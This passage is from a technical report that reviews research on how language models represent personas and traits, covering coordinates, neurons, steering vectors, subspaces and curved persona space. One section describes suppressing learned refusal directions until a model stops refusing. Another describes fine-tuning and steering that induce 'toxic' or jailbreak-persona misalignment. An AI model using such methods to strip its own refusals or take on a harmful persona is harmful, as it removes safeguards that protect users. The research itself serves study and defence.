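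The contrast is clearest for agreeableness. Deep Scan separated agreeable statements from disagreeable ones almost perfectly, but couldn't reliably separate them from extraverted or conscientious ones. This may be a limitation of the search rather than the representation, since Deep Scan doesn't learn from labels. A classifier trained on labelled statements might well have succeeded.

The good results against non-matching statements show that the selected coordinates contain information about the persona, but not that the other coordinates lack it. In the 101-coordinate example, any 50 of the first 100 coordinates identify the persona 92% of the time, although nothing sets those 50 apart from the other 50. To show that a set is special, one would have to compare it with random sets of the same size and with the unselected coordinates.

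A comparison with other methods suggests that using the whole vector may work just as well as choosing coordinates. Cintas and colleagues also tried k-means clustering, which sorts the vectors into two groups using all 4,096 coordinates. For agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, its precision averaged about 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.37. Five perfect runs and one with the two group labels swapped would give these figures. If that is what happened, choosing coordinates did not improve detection for these traits.

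### How much of the overlap is chance?

To find out whether personas have coordinates of their own, Cintas and colleagues compared the sets from the narrowest level.

| Topic | Personas | Coordinates in every set | Coordinates unique to one persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 5 | 719 (17.6%) | 15 to 57 |
| Politics | 4 | 386 (9.4%) | 84 to 227 |
| Personality | 5 | 312 (7.6%) | 62 to 209 |

They concluded that political views, and to a slightly lesser extent personality traits, have more distinct locations, whereas ethical theories share many coordinates.

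A "unique" coordinate here is one that appears in only one persona's set within a topic. It does not necessarily distinguish that persona from the others. The second level of the search tested this more directly, and precision was low for conservative (0.47) and liberal (0.57) statements, even though these are the abstract's examples of views with more distinct regions.

The numbers of coordinates shared by all sets aren't directly comparable either, because politics has one fewer persona. If each set were a random half of the layer, four sets would share 256 coordinates on average, and five would share 128.

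The sizes of the sets matter even more. Cintas and colleagues don't give a chance level for the overlaps, so the following calculation is this report's own. Suppose each persona's set were drawn at random from the layer's 4,096 coordinates, independently of the others. The expected number of coordinates shared by all the sets is 4,096 times the product of the fractions of the layer that the sets cover. The expected number unique to one persona is the size of its set times the product of the fractions that the other sets leave out.

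An appendix table that compares detection methods gives the sizes of the five personality sets: 2,210 coordinates for agreeableness, 2,692 for conscientiousness, 2,494 for openness, 1,721 for extraversion and 2,038 for neuroticism. These are 42% to 66% of the layer. Random sets of the same sizes would have

4,096 × 0.540 × 0.657 × 0.609 × 0.420 × 0.498 ≈ 185

coordinates in common. Between 53 and 141 would be unique to each persona. The observed figures, 312 in common and 62 to 209 unique, are higher on both counts, but much of the overlap and most of the uniqueness is what chance would produce.

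However, another table in the same appendix gives different sizes for three of these personas: 1,167 for agreeableness, 1,210 for conscientiousness and 1,177 for openness. The two tables report identical precision and recall, so they appear to describe the same searches.

| Personality sets | In all five | Unique to one persona |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 312 | 62 to 209 |
| Random sets, larger sizes | 185 | 53 to 141 |
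| Random sets, smaller sizes for three traits | 21 | 171 to 424 |

With the smaller sizes, the common core is about fifteen times as large as expected by chance, and the personas have fewer unique coordinates than random sets would. The evidence would then point to shared coordinates rather than separate ones. The latest revision of the preprint, from September 2025, still has both tables, and the final version, which Cintas and colleagues published that October, refers to the same appendix. Without knowing which sizes belong to the published overlaps, we can't tell whether personality traits have more coordinates of their own than expected by chance.

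Set size could also explain why ethical coordinates appear shared and political ones distinct, if the search simply returned larger sets for ethics. The tables don't give set sizes for these topics, but the overlaps can be used to estimate them. Five random sets of about 2,890 coordinates would have 719 in common and about 22 unique to each, which is within the observed range for ethics. Four random sets of about 2,270 would have 386 in common and about 200 unique to each, which fits politics. Random sets are an idealised comparison because real coordinates are correlated, but a claim that personas have distinct locations should at least explain the overlaps better than random sets do.

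At the level of whole topics, the researchers found no coordinate in all three sets and none shared by ethics and personality. Politics overlapped with ethics by about 7% and with personality by about 12%. A coordinate in all three sets is very unlikely because each topic is compared with the other two. If a, b and c are a coordinate's averages for the three topics, they can't each be above the average of the other two, since adding the three inequalities would make a + b + c greater than itself. Deep Scan compares high values rather than averages, but a similar limit applies. The narrowest level has no such limit, because each persona is compared with its own non-matching statements, so the same coordinate can rise for every persona. The small overlaps between topics therefore aren't evidence that topics are more localised than personas.

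### A single direction can look like a coordinate set

In the 101-coordinate example, the persona is one direction spread equally over 100 coordinates. Suppose a researcher runs a one-sided test at the 5% level on each coordinate and keeps those that are significantly higher for persona A. The true difference on each of the 100 coordinates is 0.4, and with n sentences per persona, the standard error of its estimate is √(2/n).

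| Sentences per persona | Standard error | Persona coordinates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | about 35 of 100 |
| 100 | 0.14 | about 88 of 100 |
| 300 | 0.08 | nearly all 100 |

The coordinates a persona seems to occupy depend on which sentences are used and how many, even when the representation is the same. With 20 sentences, the persona seems to occupy about 35 coordinates. A second researcher with 20 new sentences would also find about 35, but the two lists would share only about 12. With 300 sentences, the number of matching statements in each of Cintas and colleagues' datasets, the persona seems to occupy almost every coordinate.

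Deep Scan scores coordinates in sets, but the size of a set doesn't measure how many coordinates carry a persona. Suppose a set contains k coordinates, and the share of low p-values on each exceeds chance by an average of E. For a fixed group of sentences and a fixed threshold, the Higher Criticism score is proportional to kE/√k. Adding a coordinate with an excess of e changes this to (kE + e)/√(k + 1). For a large set, the score rises whenever e is more than about half of E. So the search keeps adding coordinates until the next one's excess is less than about half the average, however large or small that average is.

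This rule selects a large set even from noise. If a persona had no effect and the coordinates were independent, their excesses would follow a normal distribution around zero. The cut-off would fall 0.61 standard deviations above the mean, because the values above that point average 1.22, twice the cut-off. About 27% of the distribution lies above the cut-off, or some 1,100 of 4,096 coordinates. A direction with random weights would give a set of about the same size if it changed each coordinate only slightly, because its weights would also follow a normal distribution. A set of 1,200 coordinates is therefore compatible with a fixed coordinate set, a single direction spread over the whole layer, or no effect at all. The high precision in the last layer shows that the persona has some effect, but it is still compatible with a single spread-out direction.

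In the first layer above the input, for example, the search returned between 2,815 and 3,240 coordinates for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. That is most of the layer, and more than either table reports for the last layer. But these coordinates identified the persona poorly, with precision of only 0.39 to 0.60 and recall below 0.25.

Knowing whether repeated searches select the same coordinates would be more informative. Cintas and colleagues set out to find consistent locations, but they report how much precision and recall varied over their 100 runs, not how much the selected coordinates did. Even a consistent list would not rule out the direction hypothesis, since the search would keep selecting coordinates with large weights. One would also have to show that the coordinates outside the list carry little of the persona, and that the search doesn't find an equally small set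 after a random rotation of the axes.

### What else separates the statements?

Even a stable set might capture something about the statements other than the persona. For agreeableness, one matching statement is "Everyone should be treated with kindness, dignity and respect", while a non-matching one begins "I rudely insist". A coordinate that responds to pleasant language would separate these without representing agreeableness. It could also separate conscientious statements from ones about being late for meetings. It would then appear in both sets, and the two traits would seem to share part of their location.

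Neuroticism can help check this explanation because its matching statements are unpleasant, such as "My life is filled with uncertainty and difficulties". A coordinate raised by pleasant tone should tend to appear in the sets for the other four traits but not in the set for neuroticism. Tone alone therefore can't easily explain the 312 coordinates in all five sets, though it could explain overlaps among the other four. Comparing those overlaps with the ones that include neuroticism would be a simple test of whether it does.

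The political sets have a similar problem. In the published version, Cintas and colleagues found the largest overlap between the sets for conservative and liberal statements. This would be surprising if the search had mainly found a left–right distinction, because each set contains only coordinates that rise, and a coordinate that rises for one side should fall for the other. The shared coordinates may instead reflect how typical or forceful a political statement sounds.

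Similar wording could also create overlaps among the ethical theories. A matching statement for moral nihilism calls morality a human construct, and one for cultural relativism attributes right and wrong entirely to social customs. Both deny that there are absolute moral truths, while the non-matching examples for both assert that there are. The two datasets would probably share coordinates even in a model that represents neither theory. Wording can also reduce overlap. "I support marriage equality and LGBTQ rights" is a matching statement for the liberal persona and a non-matching one for the anti-LGBTQ-rights persona, which would tend to make their coordinates differ.

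Using the last token adds another complication, because the last layer's activations there are used to predict what comes next and could depend on a statement's final word or punctuation. De Varda and colleagues excluded final punctuation from their study of coordinates. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), a study of personality in language models, raises the broader concern that methods based on contrasting examples can pick up patterns of vocabulary and grammar from their data, and therefore tests its features on differently worded material.

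Cintas and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including that statements written by language models tend to have little variety and that a model might recognise text that resembles its own output. They also say that their methods find correlations, and that only controlled edits could show whether the selected coordinates cause the model to express a persona. This is hard to reconcile with elsewhere in the paper, where they describe the sets as the minimal subset that "drives" each persona. They don't search for a minimal set or test what drives the model's output.

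### Persona neurons

Other researchers have looked for personas among the neurons inside the feedforward blocks, where single units are more likely to be meaningful. *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced NPTI, a method that compares how often each neuron is active when a model expresses a trait and when it expresses the opposite. It then changes the activations of the neurons whose rates differ.

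*DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied NPTI to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which selected on average about 21,000 neurons for the high end of a Big Five trait and 22,000 for the low end. Editing these neurons changed the model's personality but also made it worse at school mathematics. Its accuracy on a standard test, initially 75%, fell by an average of 16 percentage points for the high ends and 41 for the low ends. Many of the selected neurons are evidently also used for other tasks.

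Zheng and colleagues looked for a smaller set of neurons by comparing them at the last token of 1,000 pairs of high-trait and low-trait texts. They kept a neuron only if the difference between the two groups exceeded 0.8 standard deviations and the raw difference was among the largest. This left about 710 neurons for each end of a trait, roughly 97% fewer than NPTI. Editing them scored 9.1 on a ten-point scale of trait expression, compared with 9.4 for NPTI and 8.7 for a simple prompt. Math scores fell less than with NPTI, with average drops of 10 and 5 points, but exact answers on a trivia test of factual recall fell slightly more, by 6 and 8 points.

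The two methods give sizes that differ by a factor of thirty for the same traits in the same model. The smaller figure depends on the cut-off for raw differences, which selects roughly the top 0.5% of neurons. The cut-off also explains why every trait has a similar count, between 661 and 746. The counts don't measure how many neurons a trait uses.

A strict threshold can also miss a representation entirely. In the 101-coordinate example, each persona coordinate differs by 0.4 standard deviations, so with 1,000 examples per persona, essentially none would pass a threshold of 0.8, and the persona would seem to be absent. A significance test on the same data would accept all 100, suggesting that the persona is present in nearly every coordinate.

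Nor does a small set of neurons imply a small set of coordinates in the residual stream. Zheng and colleagues' basic edit adds a fixed amount to each selected neuron. Let z be the neurons' activations in one feedforward block, d the list of added amounts (zero for every other neuron), and V the matrix through which the block writes to the stream. After the edit, the block writes

V(z + d) = Vz + Vd.

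The extra term Vd is the same for every token, so editing 70 neurons in a layer has exactly the same effect on the stream as adding one fixed vector. That vector will usually have some weight on nearly all 4,096 coordinates. A successful edit is therefore just as compatible with a persona direction in the stream.

The selected neurons may also change with the topic. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection separately for questions on 30 topics. They counted a neuron as belonging to a trait if the share of tokens on which it was active differed by more than ten percentage points between prompts for the trait and prompts for its opposite. After they reduced the results with PCA, the largest distance between two topics for one trait was comparable to the distance between different traits. Similar topics also lay close together, which they take as evidence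 that the variation is systematic.

Part of that distance may come from the threshold. Before comparing topics, Wei and colleagues assign zero to any neuron outside a topic's set. A neuron with a difference of 11 points on one topic and 9 on another therefore contributes its full value to the first and nothing to the second, although the two differences are nearly the same. Their results are evidence against a fixed list of persona neurons, but an underlying direction could be more stable than the lists.

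### Personality subnetworks

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for personas in the model's weights. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the average size of its input on text from one personality type. They then made a mask that keeps the highest-scoring weights for each output and sets the rest to zero. A second version compares two opposing types directly and assigns weights to the type they are more strongly associated with.

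The masks can change behaviour without further training. On a test of power-seeking answers, Llama 2 13B matched the intended persona 41% of the time with a prompt, up to 56.5% with a mask, and 64% with fine-tuning.

Yet the masks for opposing types were almost the same. The average difference on each of the four Myers–Briggs scales was between 0.75% and 1.34%, with the largest between introverts and extraverts. Switching between neighbouring types sometimes failed, and in an upper layer the representations of two such types had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Most of what each mask keeps is evidently needed for all the types.

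The scoring rule may contribute to this similarity. Matrices that read from the residual stream take its normalised coordinates as inputs, so a coordinate that is large for every text raises the scores of its weights in every mask. Some of the remaining difference could come from the texts used to build each mask. Comparing two masks made from separate samples of introverted text would show how much of the 1.34% difference between the introvert and extravert masks is due to personality.

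## Is a persona trait one direction or a larger subspace?

Most researchers who study personas estimate a single direction for each trait, usually as a persona vector. Adding that direction to the residual stream changes how the model behaves, but a direction can control a trait without containing everything the model represents about it. Researchers who look for further directions usually find them, and the number depends heavily on the method they use.

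### How researchers extract a persona vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced an automated procedure that needs only a trait's name and a short description. *PERSONA* reuses it for both ends of each Big Five trait and sets out the steps. A language model first writes five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The same model writes 40 questions that should bring the trait out, half for extracting the vector and half for testing it. The model under study then answers the first half under both kinds of prompt. If h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the average activation vectors for the two sets of answers, the persona vector is

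v = h̄₊ − h̄₋.

Each layer gives a different vector, and the researchers keep the one from the layer where it is most effective. They test it by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model writes:

h ← h + αv.

A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. The table gives some scores from *PERSONA*, where another language model rated the answers from 0 to 100.

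| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23 | 45 | 85 | 98 |
| Nervous | 7 | 13 | 46 | 97 |
| Solitary | 9 | 31 | 46 | 62 |
| Dependable | 69 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Self-interested | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

Steering took the model from slightly nervous to near the top of the nervousness scale. It couldn't make the model more dependable, because that score was already near the top, and it barely made the model more self-interested. The researchers attribute the small effect on self-interest to safety training. A weak response to steering doesn't show that a trait lacks a direction, since training may stop the model from expressing the trait.

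Persona vectors also work for monitoring. Anthropic gave Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured how strongly each prompt activated the trait's vector. The "evil" vector was active before the model began an evil answer, so its activation predicted the behaviour.

### What a working direction leaves open

These tests show that one direction is enough to shift a trait and to detect it, but they don't rule out other directions that also carry the trait.

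Suppose extraversion takes two forms, talkativeness and boldness, which the model represents along perpendicular directions a and b. Introverted answers are centred on zero, half of the extraverted answers are centred 4 units along a, and the other half are centred 4 units along b. The noise in every direction has a standard deviation of 1. The average difference between extraverted and introverted answers is 2a + 2b, so the persona vector points halfway between a and b. It will probably pass both tests, because steering along it makes the model both talkative and bold, and both kinds of extraverted answer are on average 4/√2, or about 2.8, standard deviations above introverted ones along it.

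Subtracting each answer's component along that vector makes the group averages equal, but the talkative answers still lie 2.8 units to one side of the introverted ones, and the bold answers lie 2.8 units to the other. Representing the trait therefore takes two directions, and the difference of averages finds only one of them.

If extraversion were a single axis, the vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" should point in exactly opposite directions. *PERSONA* finds strongly negative cosine similarities between opposite poles. It also reports that steering with the outgoing vector minus the solitary one raises extraversion more than steering with the outgoing vector alone. However, if the two vectors are exact opposites of equal length, subtracting one from the other is the same as doubling the steering coefficient α. A single axis would therefore produce this result too, so it can't reveal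 a second direction. A fairer test would scale both steering vectors to the same length.

### How widely a vector spreads over coordinates

A persona vector almost always has some weight on every coordinate, so the number of non-zero weights isn't informative. The participation ratio is a better measure of spread. For a vector v with d coordinates, it is

PR(v) = (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²)² ÷ (v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + … + v_d⁴).

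The participation ratio equals 1 if all the weight is on one coordinate, and k if k coordinates share the weight equally. The direction u in the 101-coordinate example has a participation ratio of 100.

A random direction has a ratio of about d/3, because some of its entries are large by chance. In Llama 3 8B, that would be about 1,370 of the 4,096 coordinates, and about 500 coordinates would carry half of the vector's squared length. Finding that an eighth of the coordinates carry half of a persona vector's squared length therefore doesn't show that the persona has a location, since the same would be true of a random direction. Only a ratio well below d/3 suggests that the persona favours particular coordinates.

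Outlier coordinates alone can produce a low ratio. Suppose we estimate the persona vector in the 101-coordinate example from 100 activation vectors per persona. Sampling noise on the first 100 coordinates lowers the ratio from 100 to about 70. The 101st coordinate has a standard deviation of 20, so the estimated difference there will typically be off by about 20 × √(2/100), or 2.8, which lowers the ratio to about 10. The persona would then seem to occupy a tenth as many coordinates as it really does, and the largest weight would be on a coordinate unrelated to it. Z-scoring the coordinates first brings the ratio back to about 70.

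### The space of all personas

A trait vector is computed by comparing a trait with its absence, whereas Lu and colleagues compared whole characters with one another. They collected 1,200 answers for each of 275 roles (five system prompts times 240 questions), then applied PCA to the roles' average middle-layer activations. A role could have two averages, one from answers that fully played the role and one from answers that partly did. They repeated the analysis with 240 traits, using the contrast between prompts that encouraged each trait and prompts that discouraged it.

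| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of variance among roles | Components for 70% of variance among traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

Four to seven directions account for most of the differences among some 240 trait vectors, so traits overlap a great deal by this measure, although averaging over answers before PCA also lowers the number of directions needed. The main component runs roughly from calm, methodical and conscientious to flippant, mercurial and bitter. *PERSONA* describes the Big Five vectors as approximately perpendicular, but it found that the vectors for nervous and careless point partly in the same direction. If many traits share a component, a vector labelled "conscientious" will contain some of that component as well as whatever is specific to conscientiousness.

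Directions in different models can't be compared entry by entry because their coordinates don't correspond, so Lu and colleagues measured how similar each role vector was to a given component and correlated these similarities between models. For the first component, which runs from fantastical characters to roles like the default assistant, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Later components were less similar across models. On the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but no higher than 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was only 0.56, and Gemma's component was almost unrelated to either of theirs. The trait components were more consistent, with no correlation below 0.70 among the first three. Models seem to represent what makes a character unlike the assistant in similar ways, but they are less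 alike in how they represent the differences among those characters.

The first component resembles the Assistant Axis but isn't identical to it. Their cosine similarity at the middle layer is above 0.71 in every model. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. But at 0.71, only about half of the axis's squared length lies along the component.

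A character's position on the axis also leaves much about it undetermined. The researchers had Qwen 3 32B play a role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The model answered harmfully more often when its first answer was further from the assistant end, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more harmful, so at least one other direction must distinguish them.

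Persona components captured between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations on about 18,800 responses from real chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the responses. The persona signal is therefore large enough to find, but most of the variation comes from other things, which can easily contaminate an estimated direction.

### Removing directions until the persona disappears

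To test whether a trait uses several directions, one can remove the first and look for another. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, did this for six personas: using emoji, writing in capitals, responding like an Indian assistant, answering only in Chinese, refusing to answer, and being frustrated. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B maths problems, with and without an instruction to adopt the persona, and averaged the activations over all of each prompt's tokens.

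The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train a logistic classifier, which uses a weighted sum of the coordinates, to tell prompts with the persona from prompts without it. Call its weight vector w.
2. Remove the component of every activation vector along w, by multiplying it by P = I − wwᵀ/|w|², where I is the identity matrix.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop when accuracy falls to chance, or 50%.

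The removed directions span the persona subspace, and the number of rounds is its rank. At layer 20, the ranks were 18 to 23 in Llama and 26 to 36 in Qwen.

The procedure can remove more directions than necessary, so these numbers don't establish that a persona needs 18 or more. Suppose a persona raises coordinate 1 from −1 to 1 and never affects coordinate 2. Both coordinates contain the same random noise, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier will learn to subtract coordinate 2 from coordinate 1, because this cancels the noise and identifies the persona perfectly. After the procedure removes that difference, the sum of the two coordinates still identifies the persona 69% of the time, so the procedure removes a second direction and reports a rank of 2. Removing coordinate 1 alone would have been enough, since coordinate 2 contains only noise.

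Given enough data, removing one direction is always enough to make a logistic classifier no better than a constant guess at telling two groups apart. That direction is the difference between the group averages, or the persona vector. Removing it makes the averages equal in every direction, so any weighted sum gives both groups the same average score. Because the classifier's loss is convex, spreading scores around that average can't lower the loss below that of a constant guess. Real estimates contain sampling error, so with 350 maths problems and 4,096 coordinates, each round of removal will leave part of the difference for the next.

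The method can also find too few directions. In the example of talkative and bold extraverts, it would remove the direction halfway between them and stop, because the averages would then be equal. A nonlinear classifier, which isn't limited to weighted sums, could still find the extraverts on either side. Malik and ElSherief saw something similar in Llama. After they removed the persona subspaces, linear classifiers were 49–55% accurate on held-out examples, but one kind of nonlinear classifier was 73–79% accurate. Some information about the persona therefore lies outside the subspace, in a form the method can't detect.

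The ranks are also suspiciously similar. Emoji, capital letters and refusal all have a rank of 22 in Llama, though they seem to have little in common. The rank may depend more on the model and the number of examples than on the persona. A classifier could also have partly learned to recognise the instruction's wording, because each persona came from a single sentence, such as "You are an assistant that uses emoji", and the average included that sentence's tokens. Running the procedure on two neutral instructions with different wording would show how many rounds it takes when no persona is involved.

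### Do the extra directions change behaviour?

Malik and ElSherief also tested the subspaces by scaling them. They split each activation vector into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it, and multiplied the inside part by β:

h̃ = h_outside + βh_inside.

With β = 1, nothing changes. They compared the results with those from adding or subtracting a single difference-of-averages vector. The table shows how much each method changed the persona's score in Llama when used to weaken or strengthen the persona.

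| Persona | Scaling the subspace: weaken / strengthen | Adding one vector: weaken / strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | −54% / +71% | −17% / +30% |
| Capital letters | −15% / +15% | −22% / +15% |
| Indian assistant | −79% / +93% | 0% / −3% |
| Chinese | −44% / +7% | −51% / +1% |
| Frustrated | −12% / +6% | −6% / +6% |
| Refusal | −4% / +1% | −22% / +1% |

Scaling the subspace weakened the emoji and Indian assistant personas far more than the single vector did. But the single vector weakened three of the six personas more, including refusal, on which the subspace had almost no effect. In Qwen, the subspace weakened all five personas in the comparison more than the single vector did, though the effects on Chinese and refusal were small.

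The comparison changes both the number of directions and the type of intervention. The subspace method scales a component that is already present, while the single-vector method adds a fixed amount regardless of what is there. Malik and ElSherief attribute the subspace's advantage to this difference in intervention. Isolating the value of the extra directions would require scaling the component along the single persona vector in the same way. That vector lies almost entirely inside the subspace, since only 12–25% of its length remains after the subspace is removed.

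A more direct experiment used the directions one at a time, in the order in which the classifiers found them. With the first direction alone, Llama's answers contained 9.5 emoji on average, about 70% of the 13.5 they contained with the full set. Later directions mostly built on the same answers and increasingly removed information about the content of the request.

Refusal was less uniform. The researchers extracted 22 directions from harmful requests and suppressed more and more of them until the model stopped refusing. Requests about fraud, economic harm and cyber harm often needed only the first few, while those about harassment and physical harm needed more. This could mean that the model represents different reasons for refusing along different directions. It could also mean that some refusals are simply stronger, and that suppressing any additional directions eventually disrupts them.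 Adding random directions after the first few would help separate these explanations. (Nadaf's rank-4 subspace, which comes from a different kind of contrast, shows how much such counts vary with the method.)

### What sparse autoencoders find

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation vector into parts without starting from a persona label. It is a separate network that learns to reconstruct each vector from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

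h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector and each dᵢ is a learned direction. The strengths fᵢ are never negative, and most are zero for any given token. A feature is a direction together with its strength, and many features respond to something people can recognise.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used an autoencoder to study emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning. When researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in a narrow area, such as car maintenance, it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI team trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, then ranked the features by how much their activity rose after the harmful fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and found the ten that controlled misalignment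 most strongly.

The strongest of the ten features is called the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. But all ten features had both effects to some extent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four open-weight models. Misaligned fine-tuning amplified features for jailbreak personas (characters that users invent to get around a model's safeguards), sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

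Several directions can therefore produce similar misbehaviour. This doesn't show that the misaligned persona spans ten dimensions, because some of the ten directions may be nearly parallel. The count also depends on the autoencoder's size, since a larger one often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and on the cut-offs the team used to select the features whose activity had risen most for steering.

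OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, gives better evidence for more than one direction. It examined the 1,000 features at the other end of the ranking. Restoring several of them brought misaligned models back to normal, but suppressing many of the most effective ones did little to misalign the original model. If a single axis ran from "helpful assistant" to "toxic persona", we would expect these features to work in both directions. The asymmetry suggests that losing the assistant persona and gaining a harmful one are partly separate changes. It isn't conclusive, because an aligned model could also be harder to misalign than a misaligned one is to restore.

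### A role as a mixture of features

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used the same tool to compare the default assistant with characters it plays. They gave Gemma 3 4B emotional messages and had it respond as itself or as one of four characters: a janitor in a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. In a third setting, it wrote stories about other characters. They recorded features at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I", in an early, a middle and a late layer.

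They then discarded features that were rarely active, responded equally to all settings or depended on the exact wording of the prompt. They steered with the rest and kept those with a consistent effect on the output. This left 108 features in the early layer, 225 in the middle one and 196 in the late one, out of 11,755 to 31,357 that had been active.

The assistant and its roles shared 30, 44 and 24 of these features in the three layers, while the assistant and story characters shared only 1, 7 and 4. A model playing Poppy seems to keep part of its assistant representation and add to it. In the middle layer, the additions included many features for tone, such as childlike or formal speech. Features for concepts, such as animals or teaching, became more common in the late layer. Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate detached answers from immersed role-play, and linked these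 features to drift along the Assistant Axis.

Subtracting the assistant's average activation from a role's average gives a persona vector that contains only what the role adds or suppresses. The subtraction cancels whatever the two have in common, even if the model needs it to play the role.

A role that uses many features may still have a single direction. If Poppy always activates three features with strengths 2, 1 and 1, their combined contribution is always the fixed vector 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. A second direction is necessary only if the strengths vary separately, for example if some answers are more childlike and others more doglike. So the number of features in a role doesn't determine the rank of its subspace. To find the rank, one would measure how the features vary together across many answers by the same character.

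By the same reasoning, a trait could be simpler than a character. The trait "childlike" may be close to one direction, while the character Poppy combines it with other traits in proportions that depend on the situation.

### Is persona space curved?

All the accounts so far are based on the assumption that personas combine by addition, as in a flat space. The argument that the space is curved comes from comparing many whole personas. For each of about 2,000 personas, Xu and colleagues averaged the last-token activations from 40 answers and subtracted the average for a neutral prompt. They then linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and defined the distance between two personas as the length of the shortest route through these links. A link counts as longer if it runs in a direction in which nearby personas rarely vary.

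If personas lie on a curved surface, averaging two of them could produce a state that corresponds to no coherent character. For example, averaging two points a quarter-turn apart on a circle of radius 1 gives a point only 0.71 from the centre, which is inside the circle.

The first of the researchers' two tests was the one described earlier, predicting which of two personas behaves more like a third, on about 10,000 triplets. Distance along the surface predicted this better than straight-line distance, by 11 to 12 percentage points for the quarter of pairs where the two distances differed most, but by only 1 to 1.5 points for the quarter where they differed least. The advantage also held when they measured behaviour only by multiple-choice answers. But neither distance predicts behaviour well. Even the best measure was right only 68% of the time, although the triplets were meant to be easy,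 with the dissimilar persona at least three times as far away in behaviour as the similar one.

The second test was to steer gradually from one persona to another. For the pairs where the distances differed most, following the surface made the intermediate characters more consistent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average similarity between an intermediate character's answers was 0.72, compared with 0.58 along a straight line. Human raters also found the dialogues more natural, rating them 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the straight line. For pairs where the surface was nearly flat, the two methods did about equally well.

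Some apparent curvature could come from the method. Two thousand points are few for a surface of 15 to 23 dimensions, so a route that has to pass through existing points will zigzag and be longer than the true distance, even in a flat space. The researchers checked that their curvature estimates differ between kinds of persona even where the points are equally dense, but this doesn't rule out that zigzags inflate the estimates. A stronger test would run the method on flat, artificial data with the same number of points and the same variance in each direction as the real data. If it found as much curvature there, the original result would not be evidence that persona space is curved.

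### What the evidence for a flat space shows

Supporters of a flat space point to successful vector arithmetic. In *PERSONA*, adding the vectors for outgoing and compassionate raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. For most traits, the correlation between α and the questionnaire score was above 0.9, which the paper treats as evidence of strong linearity.

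A high correlation is weak evidence that a relationship is linear, though. In the steering scores above, equal steps in α raised nervousness by 6, then 33, then 51 points, yet the correlation between α and the score is 0.95. With only a few points, any steadily rising curve can produce a high correlation. The curve in these scores isn't good evidence of curved activations either, because it could come from how the judge scores answers.

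Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, offer a theoretical case. They measure a model's default personality by finding how far its neutral activations lie along the line from "trait discouraged" to "trait encouraged". If v is the persona vector and n is the neutral average minus the discouraged average, the position is

c = (n·v) ÷ (v·v).

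A model with c = 0.3 is 30% of the way along, and its trait score is 30% of the way between the scores at the two ends. The researchers also prove theorems about adding persona vectors, including that a model can express two perpendicular traits together but can't fully express two traits that point in opposing directions.

The theorems assume that persona space is approximately flat over small distances, so they can't show that it is flat overall. Ma and colleagues assume that a small change δ to the activations alters a trait's score in proportion to δ's component along the persona vector, with an error of at most L|δ|², where L is a constant. Smooth curved surfaces also meet this condition. The assumption is weakest for the scoring method, because it interpolates across the whole distance between the two ends.

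The results from vector arithmetic and the evidence for curvature could both be right, because they mostly come from different tests. Vector arithmetic usually starts from the default assistant and makes limited changes, while the strongest evidence for curvature comes from pairs of personas for which the route along the surface is much longer than the straight line. A trait can also keep a constant direction within a curved persona space, just as height above the plane of the equator is measured along one direction even though the globe's surface is curved.

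Curvature would undermine persona vectors only if the trait's direction changed from one character to another. A direct test would extract the vector for nervousness with the model playing a teacher, a pirate and a judge, and compare the differences between characters with the differences between repeated extractions from the same character. If the vectors differ no more between characters than within one, a single direction describes the trait for all the characters tested.

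## How can the choice of dimensionality reduction change the answer?

The number of directions a persona seems to need depends partly on how researchers prepare the activations. They decide whether to rescale the coordinates, how many components to keep, and whether to average answers first. Each choice can make a persona prominent or remove it from the analysis, even though the model is the same.

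### The invented example under PCA

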